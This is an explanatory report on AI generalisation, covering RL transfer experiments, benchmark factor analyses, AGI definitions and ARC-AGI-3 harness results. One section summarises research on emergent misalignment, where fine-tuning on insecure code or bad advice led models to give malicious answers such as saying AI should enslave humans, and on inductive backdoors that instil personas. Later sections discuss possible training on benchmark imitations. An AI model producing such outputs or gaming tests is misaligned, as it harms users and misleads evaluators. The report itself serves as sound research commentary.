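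This doesn't show that RL created those strategies. If the base model used a strategy 5% of the time, there would be a 44% chance of not seeing it in 16 attempts. Larger samples make such misses less likely, so the researchers also ran 1,024 attempts per question on several benchmarks. On the 2024 AIME, training doubled Qwen's accuracy on a single attempt, from 16% to 33%, but the number of questions it solved at least once fell from 27 of 30 to 25. The base model had solved one of the two lost questions only three times and the other only once, so the drop could easily be chance.

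A Qwen model trained on both mathematics and code showed a clearer loss. One problem was to add up the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and at least one of the correct programs saved time by sorting the numbers first. The trained model never solved it, because every program it wrote ran out of time. The formula predicts this result when a task needs a strategy that training has suppressed.

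Gemma's results are harder to explain by reweighting alone. In one planning problem, the model had to move coloured boxes to their targets in a set order. Before training it failed all 1,024 times, which puts its chance of success below about 0.3%. After training on mathematics it succeeded 749 times, or 73%. If reweighting alone caused this improvement, the strategies that training favoured had a combined probability of at most 0.4% in the base model, and training discarded almost everything Gemma normally did. It seems more likely that Gemma also became better at carrying out its plans. Cheng, Hao and colleagues similarly found that their trained models solved zebra puzzles that the base models missed even after many attempts, but the training had included zebra puzzles.

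### Habits that spread further than skills

Training a model in a narrow domain can change how it behaves in other domains without making it more capable. In the experiment with Qwen and Gemma, training on math problems made both models somewhat less reliable at refusing harmful requests, even though none of the problems involved refusals.

Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, traced some of these side effects to incidental features of the training data. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on one dataset at a time. Training on code raised its score on school mathematics problems by 9.4 points, while training on arithmetic, which is closer in subject, raised it by only 3.6. Answers in the code dataset were about as long as worked solutions, and those in the arithmetic dataset were much shorter. The model had apparently learned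 how long an answer should be, which matters when it needs to write out its reasoning. Training on mathematics slightly reduced its programming score, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found with RL.

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that training in one domain can also spread harmful behaviour to others. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The fine-tuned model then gave malicious answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, sometimes saying, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no malicious answers to these questions. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security, so the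 model seems to have generalised from the deception rather than from the flawed code alone.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect without training on code in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned open-weight models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. The models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters.

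Harmless behaviour can also spread. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to use outdated names for birds. The model then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, for instance by citing the telegraph as a major recent invention. They also fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless personal details that matched Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. No single detail identified him, but the model took on his persona and expressed his views.

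One hidden explanation, a 19th-century speaker, fits all the training examples, just as Paris did when GPT-3.5 inferred the identity of City 50337. The model had already learned how such a person would write, so fine-tuning only had to make that way of writing more likely. A skill missing from pretraining can't spread like this. That would explain why a few thousand examples can change a model's apparent character across every subject, while thousands of mathematics problems barely improve its performance on knights and knaves puzzles.

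### From small open models to frontier models

The experiments on skills used models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, and the evidence about the effect of size is mixed. Harmon and colleagues found that larger models generally forgot less. Hu and colleagues found that as models grew, gains in the training domain increased more than gains elsewhere. In the six-domain study, the pattern of transfer was much the same at 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. These results don't support a confident prediction about far larger models in either direction.

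The short training runs also limit the comparison. Cheng, Huang and colleagues fitted curves to Qwen's scores over the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350. The curves predicted later scores well in mathematics but less reliably in programming and planning. If transfer is hard to predict even when training runs less than twice as long, experiments of this length can't establish what happens in a frontier laboratory's much longer runs.

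Frontier developers also train on many domains together, and they buy training environments to add more domains. Their models may therefore rarely show the losses that appear when a small model is trained only on mathematics. Gains from transfer would be harder to identify, because a model that does well in law may have been trained on law.

Small open models allow researchers to control the training data and repeat a run with one thing changed. Using these models, researchers have shown that reinforcement learning on mathematics can improve some other skills, and that the result depends on the starting model, the order of training and how the test extracts answers. Only the developer of a frontier model can test it this directly, which would mean leaving one domain out of its reinforcement learning and comparing its performance in that domain with that of an otherwise identical model trained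 on it.

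## What scores across many tests show

Frontier developers rarely publish experiments that isolate transfer, so outsiders look for indirect evidence in models' scores on different tests. If the models that do well in law also tend to do well in chemistry and programming, a single ability might explain all three results. Psychologists have made this argument about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed a single "general intelligence", or g, to explain the pattern.

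### One component from three tests

Suppose fifty models take tests in law, chemistry and programming, and the correlation between each pair of tests is 0.8. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores on one test could be calculated exactly from the scores on the other, and 0 would mean that they had no linear relationship. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between models.

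The first step is to put the tests on the same scale, so that the scores on each have a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. The three tests together then have a variance of 3. Since every pair is equally correlated, the best weights are equal. The variance of the plain sum of the three scores is the three variances plus twice each of the three correlations, or 3 + 6 × 0.8 = 7.8. The method requires the squares of the weights to add up to 1, so each weight is 1/√3, which divides the variance by 3:

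variance of the first component = 7.8 / 3 = 2.6

share of the total = 2.6 / 3 = 87%

A single number for each model therefore preserves 87% of the variation in the table. If the tests had been uncorrelated, it would have preserved only a third. When the first component is this large and all its weights are positive, researchers call it a general factor.

At least two different causes could produce this table. Suppose first that models differ in one underlying ability, g, and that each score is

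score = √0.8 × g + √0.2 × e

where e is a random part, separate for each test, and g and e both have a variance of 1. Two tests have only g in common, so their correlation is √0.8 × √0.8 = 0.8.

Now suppose that no such ability exists, and training a model in law, chemistry or programming does nothing for its skill in the other two. Developers with more money, however, buy more data and training in all three. If b is the developer's budget, each score is √0.8 × b + √0.2 × e. The correlations are again 0.8, and the first component again accounts for 87% of the variance.

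More tests of the same kind wouldn't tell the two cases apart, because the two formulas are identical except for the letter. That requires a transfer experiment, such as training a model on law alone and checking whether it gets better at chemistry.

Psychologists have the same difficulty with people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes psychometric g, just the first component of the test scores, from psychological g, a real capacity that causes the scores to rise together. Psychometric g is well established. It typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in people's scores, and different sets of tests yield nearly the same factor. Whether psychological g exists is still disputed. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the correlations could arise without it if every test drew on a large sample of small abilities and the samples overlapped.

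### Deep and contingent worlds

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index that combines 39 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model, which predicts the model's results on the individual benchmarks well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the data behind the index, limited to benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half the variance, and its weights were positive and fairly even across tests as different as answering graduate-level science questions and fixing software bugs.

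The share depends on the number of tests as well as how strongly they correlate, so one half is not directly comparable with the 87% in the example. For K tests with the same correlation r between every pair, the share is (1 + (K − 1)r)/K. With a dozen or more tests, a share of one half corresponds to a typical correlation a little under 0.5. The figure is approximate because many models had not taken every test. Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from the five most similar models, which could make the tests seem more strongly correlated than they are.

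The second component was borderline significant when compared with components from random data. Tests of office work and computer use had positive weights on it, while tests of vision and very hard mathematics had negative weights. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, which explains the "Claudiness" in the title.

Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce such data. In the "deep" world, one ability underlies performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and developers work on each separately because customers want them all. AlphaGo seemed to fit the contingent world, while early language models seemed closer to the deep one because training on ordinary web text let them outperform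 programs designed for particular language tasks.

Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on models that write code and carry out tasks on a computer. In a purely deep world, those models should have been exceptional at advanced mathematics, but they were not. The five Claude models came out between June 2024 and May 2025, however, and the pattern may not hold for later ones. Overall scores can't show whether it does, because models with similar scores could still have quite different strengths. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, both from 2026, are less than a point apart in Epoch AI's table of index values, well within the margin of error.

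Developers' spending is better evidence. They pay heavily for specialised data, including reinforcement learning environments for particular industries, and would have less reason to if improvement in one field carried over to the rest. This isn't decisive either, since training in those environments might also generalise well. Epoch AI suggests checking whether a test that no developer had prepared for correlates with the general factor, though outsiders can't easily tell which tests those are.

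### The general factor over time

Krakauer studied whether the general factor changed as models developed. He collected the scores of 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though more than half of the possible scores were missing. The table gives the first component's share of the variance on four tests, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming.

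| Models released | Number of models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period began with the first reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. Krakauer concludes that the general factor rose while every laboratory took the same approach, using larger networks and more data, then fell as laboratories began to specialise.

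The samples are too small to establish this. Krakauer checked his results by shuffling the scores on each test, which destroys any real relationship between tests. With seven models, the first component of the shuffled scores still reached 64% about one time in twenty. Chance can produce such a share more easily with four models, so the last figure is almost no evidence of how much the tests had in common. Krakauer accepts that the data can't confirm a second factor in this period. The fall from 92% to 80% has slightly more support, but it could have happened without any models specialising. Once the best models are all near full marks on a test, the remaining differences between them are largely noise, and the test's correlations with other tests weaken.

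He also argues that abilities trade off against one another underneath the general factor. After he removed the first component from five tests, 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Most of this follows from the method itself. Removing a component with nearly equal weights leaves each model with remainders that add up to roughly zero, so a model above zero on some tests must be below it on others. If the remainders on the five tests have equal variance, their correlations must average −0.25 whatever the models are like. The correlations that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics went with graduate-level science, and school mathematics with programming.

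Krakauer's most useful result is that general progress over time can't explain the whole general factor. Newer models tend to do better than older ones on every test, so any collection that spans several years will show such a factor. Among 19 models, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance on the five tests, and it still accounted for 77% after he subtracted each test's trend over time. Differences in budgets could still explain the whole factor, because some developers are richer than others at any given date.

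Model size is another possible common cause. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, Kearns (2025) asks whether benchmarks measure the abilities that people take them to measure, which psychologists call construct validity. A mathematics benchmark lacks it if models score well because they saw the answers in training. Kearns analysed results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and found that the dominant factor in the usual analysis seemed to be a proxy for the number of parameters. Psychologists never had to allow for anything similar, because no known measurement predicts people's test scores as strongly as size predicts a model's.

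Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, and those capabilities influence test scores, which also contain measurement error. This model removed the dominant factor and predicted scores on tests left out of the analysis better than a rival method that estimates capabilities without allowing for measurement error. The result weakens the case for a general ability separate from size, but it doesn't explain why size helps. A larger network may be better at one general kind of prediction, or it may have room for more separate skills.

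### Scores measured against people

A general factor describes differences between models, so it doesn't show how any of them compares with people. Every model could be far better than people at law and far worse at interpreting pictures. If the models that did best at one also did best at the other, scores in the two areas would still be strongly correlated.

*A Definition of AGI*, published in 2025 by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It bases its list of abilities on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of human intelligence that places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it and narrow ones at the bottom. The ten domains are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving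 them, vision, hearing and speed, and each counts for 10% of the total score.

GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. These scores are from 2025, and the team's site lists no later model. Both did well in domains that depend on knowledge but had serious gaps elsewhere, especially in storing long-term memories, where GPT-5 scored zero.

The theory behind the ten domains comes from correlations between people's test scores. Models' abilities may group differently, so one improvement in training could raise scores in three domains, while another domain could split into largely unrelated parts. The equal weights are also a choice, which Hendrycks and colleagues say they made to prioritise breadth. A score of 57% therefore doesn't mean that 57% of the work is done.

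Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the averaging. In an ordinary average, excellent mathematics can make up for having no long-term memory, although a person with such a gap would be severely impaired. He replaces the average with a family of averages:

AGI(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores, from 0 to 1, and p sets how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. The formula gives the ordinary average when p is 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and gives the harmonic mean when p is −1. For two scores of 90% and 10%, the three means are 50%, 30% and 18%. Fourati averages the results for values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (his figure for the ordinary average, one point above the team's) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

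The objection is sound for work that needs every ability at once. Skill at algebra would not make up for memory loss in a system that ran a company but forgot each day's decisions overnight. For other work, such as answering separate questions about tax, the ordinary average may be more accurate. The 24% is also less reliable than it looks, because it depends on how zeros are treated. A single zero would reduce the geometric mean to zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth. With that floor, GPT-5's geometric mean is 16%. With a floor of 1%, the same model's would be about 40%.

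### Ten faculties and a sample of adults

In March 2026, Google DeepMind proposed a different standard in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The paper lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. It adds two that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition. The framework covers only what people can do, while co-author Shane Legg's earlier formula with Hutter covered every environment a computer could simulate.

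Burnell and colleagues want the test questions kept private, so that developers can't train on them, and the results checked independently. A large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take the same tests under the same conditions. For each faculty, the result would be the percentage of people the system outperforms. The team avoids combining the ten results into one number, because a high score for reasoning could then obscure a low one for memory.

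They say a system that beats the median person in all ten faculties is likely to do well in many real situations. If people's faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, it would be one in eleven. In either case most people would fall short of this standard, so a model that falls short of it might still be as general as many of them.

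The framework has not yet settled anything about current models, because the profiles in the paper are hypothetical. The team found large gaps in the existing tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to build the missing tests. The framework paper also recommends testing whole systems, including their tools, because people will use them that way. It acknowledges that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it.

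### Measuring jaggedness

Researchers call a model jagged if it is very strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find no harder. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, also at Google DeepMind, propose a way to measure this. For each task, they take the model's score, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation. A result of 2 means that the model is two standard deviations above the average person. They cap the results at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one enormous superhuman score doesn't swamp the rest. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results:

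J = √( (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² )

where zᵢ is the capped result on task i, z̄ is the average over all tasks and N is the number of tasks. A model that was equally far above or below people on every task would have an index of 0.

Morris and colleagues use only two tasks in their worked example. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in competition mathematics and 1.02 below it in visual reasoning, which gives an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 above average in mathematics and 0.47 above in visual reasoning. Its index was lower, at 0.91, and they describe it as the smoother model.

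Part of this smoothing comes from the tests themselves. Gemini 3 Pro already had 14.25 out of 15 marks on the mathematics test, so the score for its best skill could hardly rise further. A model with full marks on both tests would have an index of about 0.47, because full marks are 2.50 standard deviations above average on one test and 1.57 on the other. The cap causes a similar problem, because a model 3 standard deviations above people in one skill and 30 above in another would count as perfectly smooth.

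The index also depends on which tasks go into it. The paper suggests choosing them from lists of cognitive abilities, from practical skills or from what people use models for, and a model could be smooth on one list and jagged on another. Its two-task figures only illustrate the method. A model can be jagged, meaning that its abilities are uneven compared with a person's, even if models that do better on one test tend to do better on others, which is what the general factor measures. Showing that a current model is jagged therefore doesn't show that it lacks a general ability.

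### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might look back on this period, and perhaps this model, as the time when AGI was created, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. He was less definite when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account from The New Stack quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026).

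Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, went further on 6 September and declared that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Brockman answered that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", in a post reproduced in ASCII.jp's *「AGIは到来した」* (2026). Brockman's statement allows for any of the three models, so it can't depend on anything that Astra in particular can do.

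Huang offered no definition of AGI and no further evidence, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026). Nvidia made the processors that trained Astra, and his post mentioned that another 400,000 were coming into use. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* pointed out this financial interest and that he had made the same declaration earlier in the year. He may still be right, but his interest is a good reason to ask how he would measure AGI.

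R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that Huang did define AGI on the earlier occasion, as an AI agent that could create an app that briefly went viral and was worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Founding and running a company is close to Ngo's example of a job that nobody can train a system for directly, so Huang's definition leaves out the part of generality that is hardest to get by training for each task.

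Earlier in 2026, Brockman was more specific, saying that OpenAI was "70 to 80% there". He expected AGI within a couple of years, and thought it would still be jagged but have a minimum level of competence at almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. This could be tested, but only by looking for the tasks a model does worst. High scores on a selection of benchmarks can't confirm it. DeepMind's framework would be a better test, but its profiles are still hypothetical, and Hendrycks and colleagues list no score for Astra.

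Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, replied that announcing AGI without first defining it muddies the debate. Expansión reports that he acknowledged Astra's progress in areas such as programming but thought it still fell short of conventional definitions of AGI. He had set out his reasoning earlier in the year with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, in response to an essay in *Nature* claiming that AGI already existed. Their response, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that the term originally meant flexible competence in new situations, and that some researchers have weakened it to mean success on benchmarks.

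They are right that success on known tests is weak evidence of flexibility because, as Chollet argued, developers can raise a model's skill on those tests by adding training data. Their further claim, that models only approximate intelligence statistically, is a weaker argument. An approximation that coped with unfamiliar situations as well as people do would meet the definition they defend, however it worked inside. Marcus also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, so he has endorsed a standard that someone could apply to Astra.

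OpenAI's best evidence for flexibility was Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments. Astra scored almost perfectly with software designed by OpenAI, but much lower with the standard software. Live Science reports that ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, does not consider even a perfect score proof of AGI, because the puzzles are closed and always respond to the same action in the same way, unlike most situations people deal with.

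## Learning unfamiliar tasks and retaining what was learned

François Chollet started the ARC-AGI series in 2019 to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks, in line with his view that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills. In each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorised answers don't help, and there are too few examples to find the rule statistically.

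ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning per puzzle. People took about five minutes on each, up from 30 seconds. In December 2025 the best commercial model scored 37.6%, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest model had reached 90.4% by July 2026.

### A game without instructions

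ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with 135 small games. Each game's controls are some combination of five keys, an undo button and clicks on a grid cell. In one game, tu93, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. She isn't told what the controls do, what the shapes stand for or what counts as winning. She tries an action, looks at what changed and gradually works out that she is in a maze. She also has to discover how to deal with guards and predict the movements of patrols. Nothing moves until she acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

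*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test made up of games that leave out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". Players need only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide. The first level of each game is easy enough that random actions sometimes complete it, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones.

### Counting actions against people's

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, including those spent finding out the rules. Thinking costs nothing. For each completed level, the score is

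S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Here a is the number of actions the model took and h is the human baseline, the median number of actions among people who completed the level on their first try. Squaring the ratio increases the penalty for extra actions, so a model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level. The cap of 1.15 limits the credit for using unusually few actions. The model gets zero for a level it doesn't complete, and later levels count for more.

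Suppose a game has five levels, with weights of 1 to 5, and a baseline of 10 actions for each level. A model completes the first three levels in 10, 20 and 40 actions, then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, so its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / 15 = 11%

Its total score on the test is the average over all games.

ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, but this doesn't mean that a typical person solves them all. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them completed. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates from the published logs that the average tester scored 48%. A model that matches the baseline on every level therefore does much better than an average person.

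### From 0.5% to nearly full marks

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the April revision of the paper. Two newer models scored lower, GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Chollet said that any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI, Semafor reported. On 24 July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%.

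GPT-6 Astra's results followed in September. ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses, which are the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. Its best score was 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses the developer's own way of managing memory. The table gives the scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* at each setting for how much the model reasons before acting.

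| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Several other models have since reached or come close to full marks. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October 2026, then Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100.00% in November. These scores are probably from the Provider Adapter harness, since Astra scored far lower on the other harness.

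### What the model remembers between moves

OpenAI had complained about the common harness in July, when its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Each frame has 4,096 cells, at roughly one character per cell, so the history held about 40 frames. People take about 50 actions to complete one level of a public game. By the end of such a level, the model could no longer see the start of the level or the earlier levels where it had learned the rules.

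OpenAI changed two settings so that Sol kept its private reasoning from turn to turn and used compaction instead of deleting old messages. In compaction, the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. With no further training, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. Much of its low score had come from forgetting what it had already worked out.

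Astra's results support the same explanation. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning on the Provider Adapter harness than at maximum effort on the Standard harness. If the model does no private reasoning, the harness should have little to preserve except the history of the game. The no-reasoning score's rise from 35.2% to 96.7% between the two harnesses therefore suggests that handling the history well matters a great deal, even apart from keeping the reasoning.

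Memory explains only part of the difference. On the Standard harness, Astra's best score was about eight times Sol's. With OpenAI's settings, Sol still reached only 38.3%, on public games that are easier than the ones in Astra's official test. Astra seems to learn the games better and to write more useful notes about them. It recorded positions, rules and plans in a compact shorthand of its own. One note listed, in order, three changes to make to coloured mechanisms.

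ARC Prize defended its approach by saying that a shared interface allows a fair comparison between developers, The Decoder reported. It also had good reason to distrust software that people build around a model for a particular test. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game with a harness from Duke University and zero without it, but on another game it scored zero with or without the harness. The harness supplied a strategy that worked for only some games. Retained reasoning and compaction are different because OpenAI uses them in its ordinary products, and they contain nothing about the games.

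Both harnesses measure something useful. The Provider Adapter harness better measures how well the whole system learns an unfamiliar game, since a person who forgot her reasoning after every move would play badly too. The Standard harness tests whether a model can predict which conclusions it will need and write them down. That ability matters in any job too long for the model's working memory, and Astra was far from perfect at it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

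### Practice on similar puzzles

Keeping a test secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can still train it on close imitations. The developer has a model generate new puzzles in the same style and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, then trains on the reasoning that succeeded. Repeating this can produce millions of examples. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 believe that something like this happened with the first two ARC-AGI tests, whether or not anyone intended it. When they gave Gemini 3 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, its reasoning matched the numbers in the grids to the colours ARC uses, such as 3 for green, even though the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test.

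The designers of the third test tried to make such practice less useful by publishing only 25 games and giving the hidden ones largely different mechanics. They also checked whether one program that solved two games could be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If it could, the games were probably too alike. The check uses the same idea as Kolmogorov complexity, since things that share a pattern can be described more briefly together than separately.

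A developer could still invent hundreds of its own games with the same grid and controls. It is unclear from ARC Prize's account of Astra whether OpenAI did so. The rise from under 1% to over 60% in six months is as consistent with targeted practice on such games as with general improvement.

Other models' scores give some reason to suspect that Astra's success may not carry over when the format changes again. In ARC Prize's results, Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5%, 78.1% and 5.81% on the same three tests. A model with a general ability to work out unfamiliar rules shouldn't do so much worse when the puzzles become interactive. Some of the difference may come from the harness, given how it affected Sol, but these models' success on the older puzzles probably comes largely from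 practice.

Some informal evidence of learning also comes from outside the series. OpenAI cites a demonstration by Ethan Mollick in which Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training data ended. The game resembles its predecessor, which many people have written about, so it was only partly unfamiliar. A better test would use new games in a new format and run before any developer had seen an example.

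### The over-practised student

Ilya Sutskever made a broader criticism in November 2025, before any of these results, when he told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He had long experience of the subject, but also a commercial interest in the claim, because after leaving OpenAI he had founded Safe Superintelligence, which is looking for a different way to train models.

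Sutskever wanted to explain why models did so well on hard tests but had so little economic effect. In his example, a user asks a model to fix a bug in a program. The model apologises and introduces a second bug. When the user points this out, it apologises again and brings back the first. Sutskever suspected that developers choose exercises for reinforcement learning based partly on the tests they want models to score well on. If models also generalise poorly, they will do much better on those tests than in ordinary work.

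Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming, in which contestants solve problems within a time limit. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever said that models are like the first student, but more so, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

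The comparison illustrates how strong test results and weak judgement can go together, but it doesn't show that practice causes the weakness. The second student reached a high standard in a hundredth of the time, so she was presumably more able to begin with, and the first might have had an even worse career without the practice. Sutskever accepted that she had something extra, which he called the "it" factor. He didn't say what it was, though he said he had ideas about the missing principle that he couldn't discuss in public.

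The claim that AI models generalise worse than people can mean that they need more examples to learn something, perform less reliably when conditions change, or fail to retain what they have learned. Later evidence has different implications for each of these.

### Sample efficiency

Sample efficiency is how much a learner gets out of each example. Sutskever and Patel discussed a teenager who learns to drive in about ten hours. Evolution might explain this, since our ancestors needed good vision and movement for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and both are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. Sutskever concluded that people probably have a better general way of learning. The argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because mathematics and programming may draw on much older abilities, such as planning and a sense of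 space.

Astra now plays new games more efficiently than people, by ARC Prize's measure. On the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once frontier models work out a game's rules, they generally play about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected that an AI able to solve a game would still need far more exploration than a person.

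These figures leave out everything the model learned before the game started. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day would encounter about 160 million by age 15. A training collection of 15 trillion tokens is tens of thousands of times larger. So Sutskever's point still stands that people learn from a tiny fraction of the data and know less, but understand what they know more deeply. The players in ARC Prize's study also had earlier experience, and many had played video games for years, but none had learned from anything close to that much data.

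The score also excludes the cost of computation. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Since Sutskever spoke, models with this enormous preparation have become able to learn some new tasks from very little experience.

### Robustness

Sutskever called people's robustness "really staggering" and attributed it to a reliable inner sense of how well things are going. A teenager who can drive one car can drive another on an unfamiliar road, and she notices when she is driving badly. In reinforcement learning, a value function plays a similar role. It estimates how well the system is doing during a task, so the system can learn before the final result.

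Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the harness, which manages the model's memory. On one harness, it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of reasoning effort. On the other, it ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, with the same games and rules. A model this sensitive to how its memory is managed could fail unexpectedly when a customer sets it up differently.

The games also test only one kind of robustness, because they are deterministic and have no opponent who adapts to the player's strategy. People are not uniformly robust on these games either, since the average tester's estimated score was less than half. But success in a closed game is little evidence of whether a model would notice that a client had changed her mind, or would stop alternating between two bugs. Sutskever's criticism about robustness has been answered much less fully than his criticism about sample efficiency.

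### Why learning in context disappears

Astra learns in context during a game, so what it learns lasts only as long as its context, which is the text and reasoning state the model can use at that moment. If it plays the same maze the next day, it has to discover the guards again.

Notes can fill part of this gap. A harness can save what the model wrote and put it into the next prompt. When the stored documents are too long for a prompt, a retrieval system can search them and insert the passages that seem relevant. Both methods have an advantage over training, because models combine facts in a prompt far more easily than facts they have to recall from their parameters.

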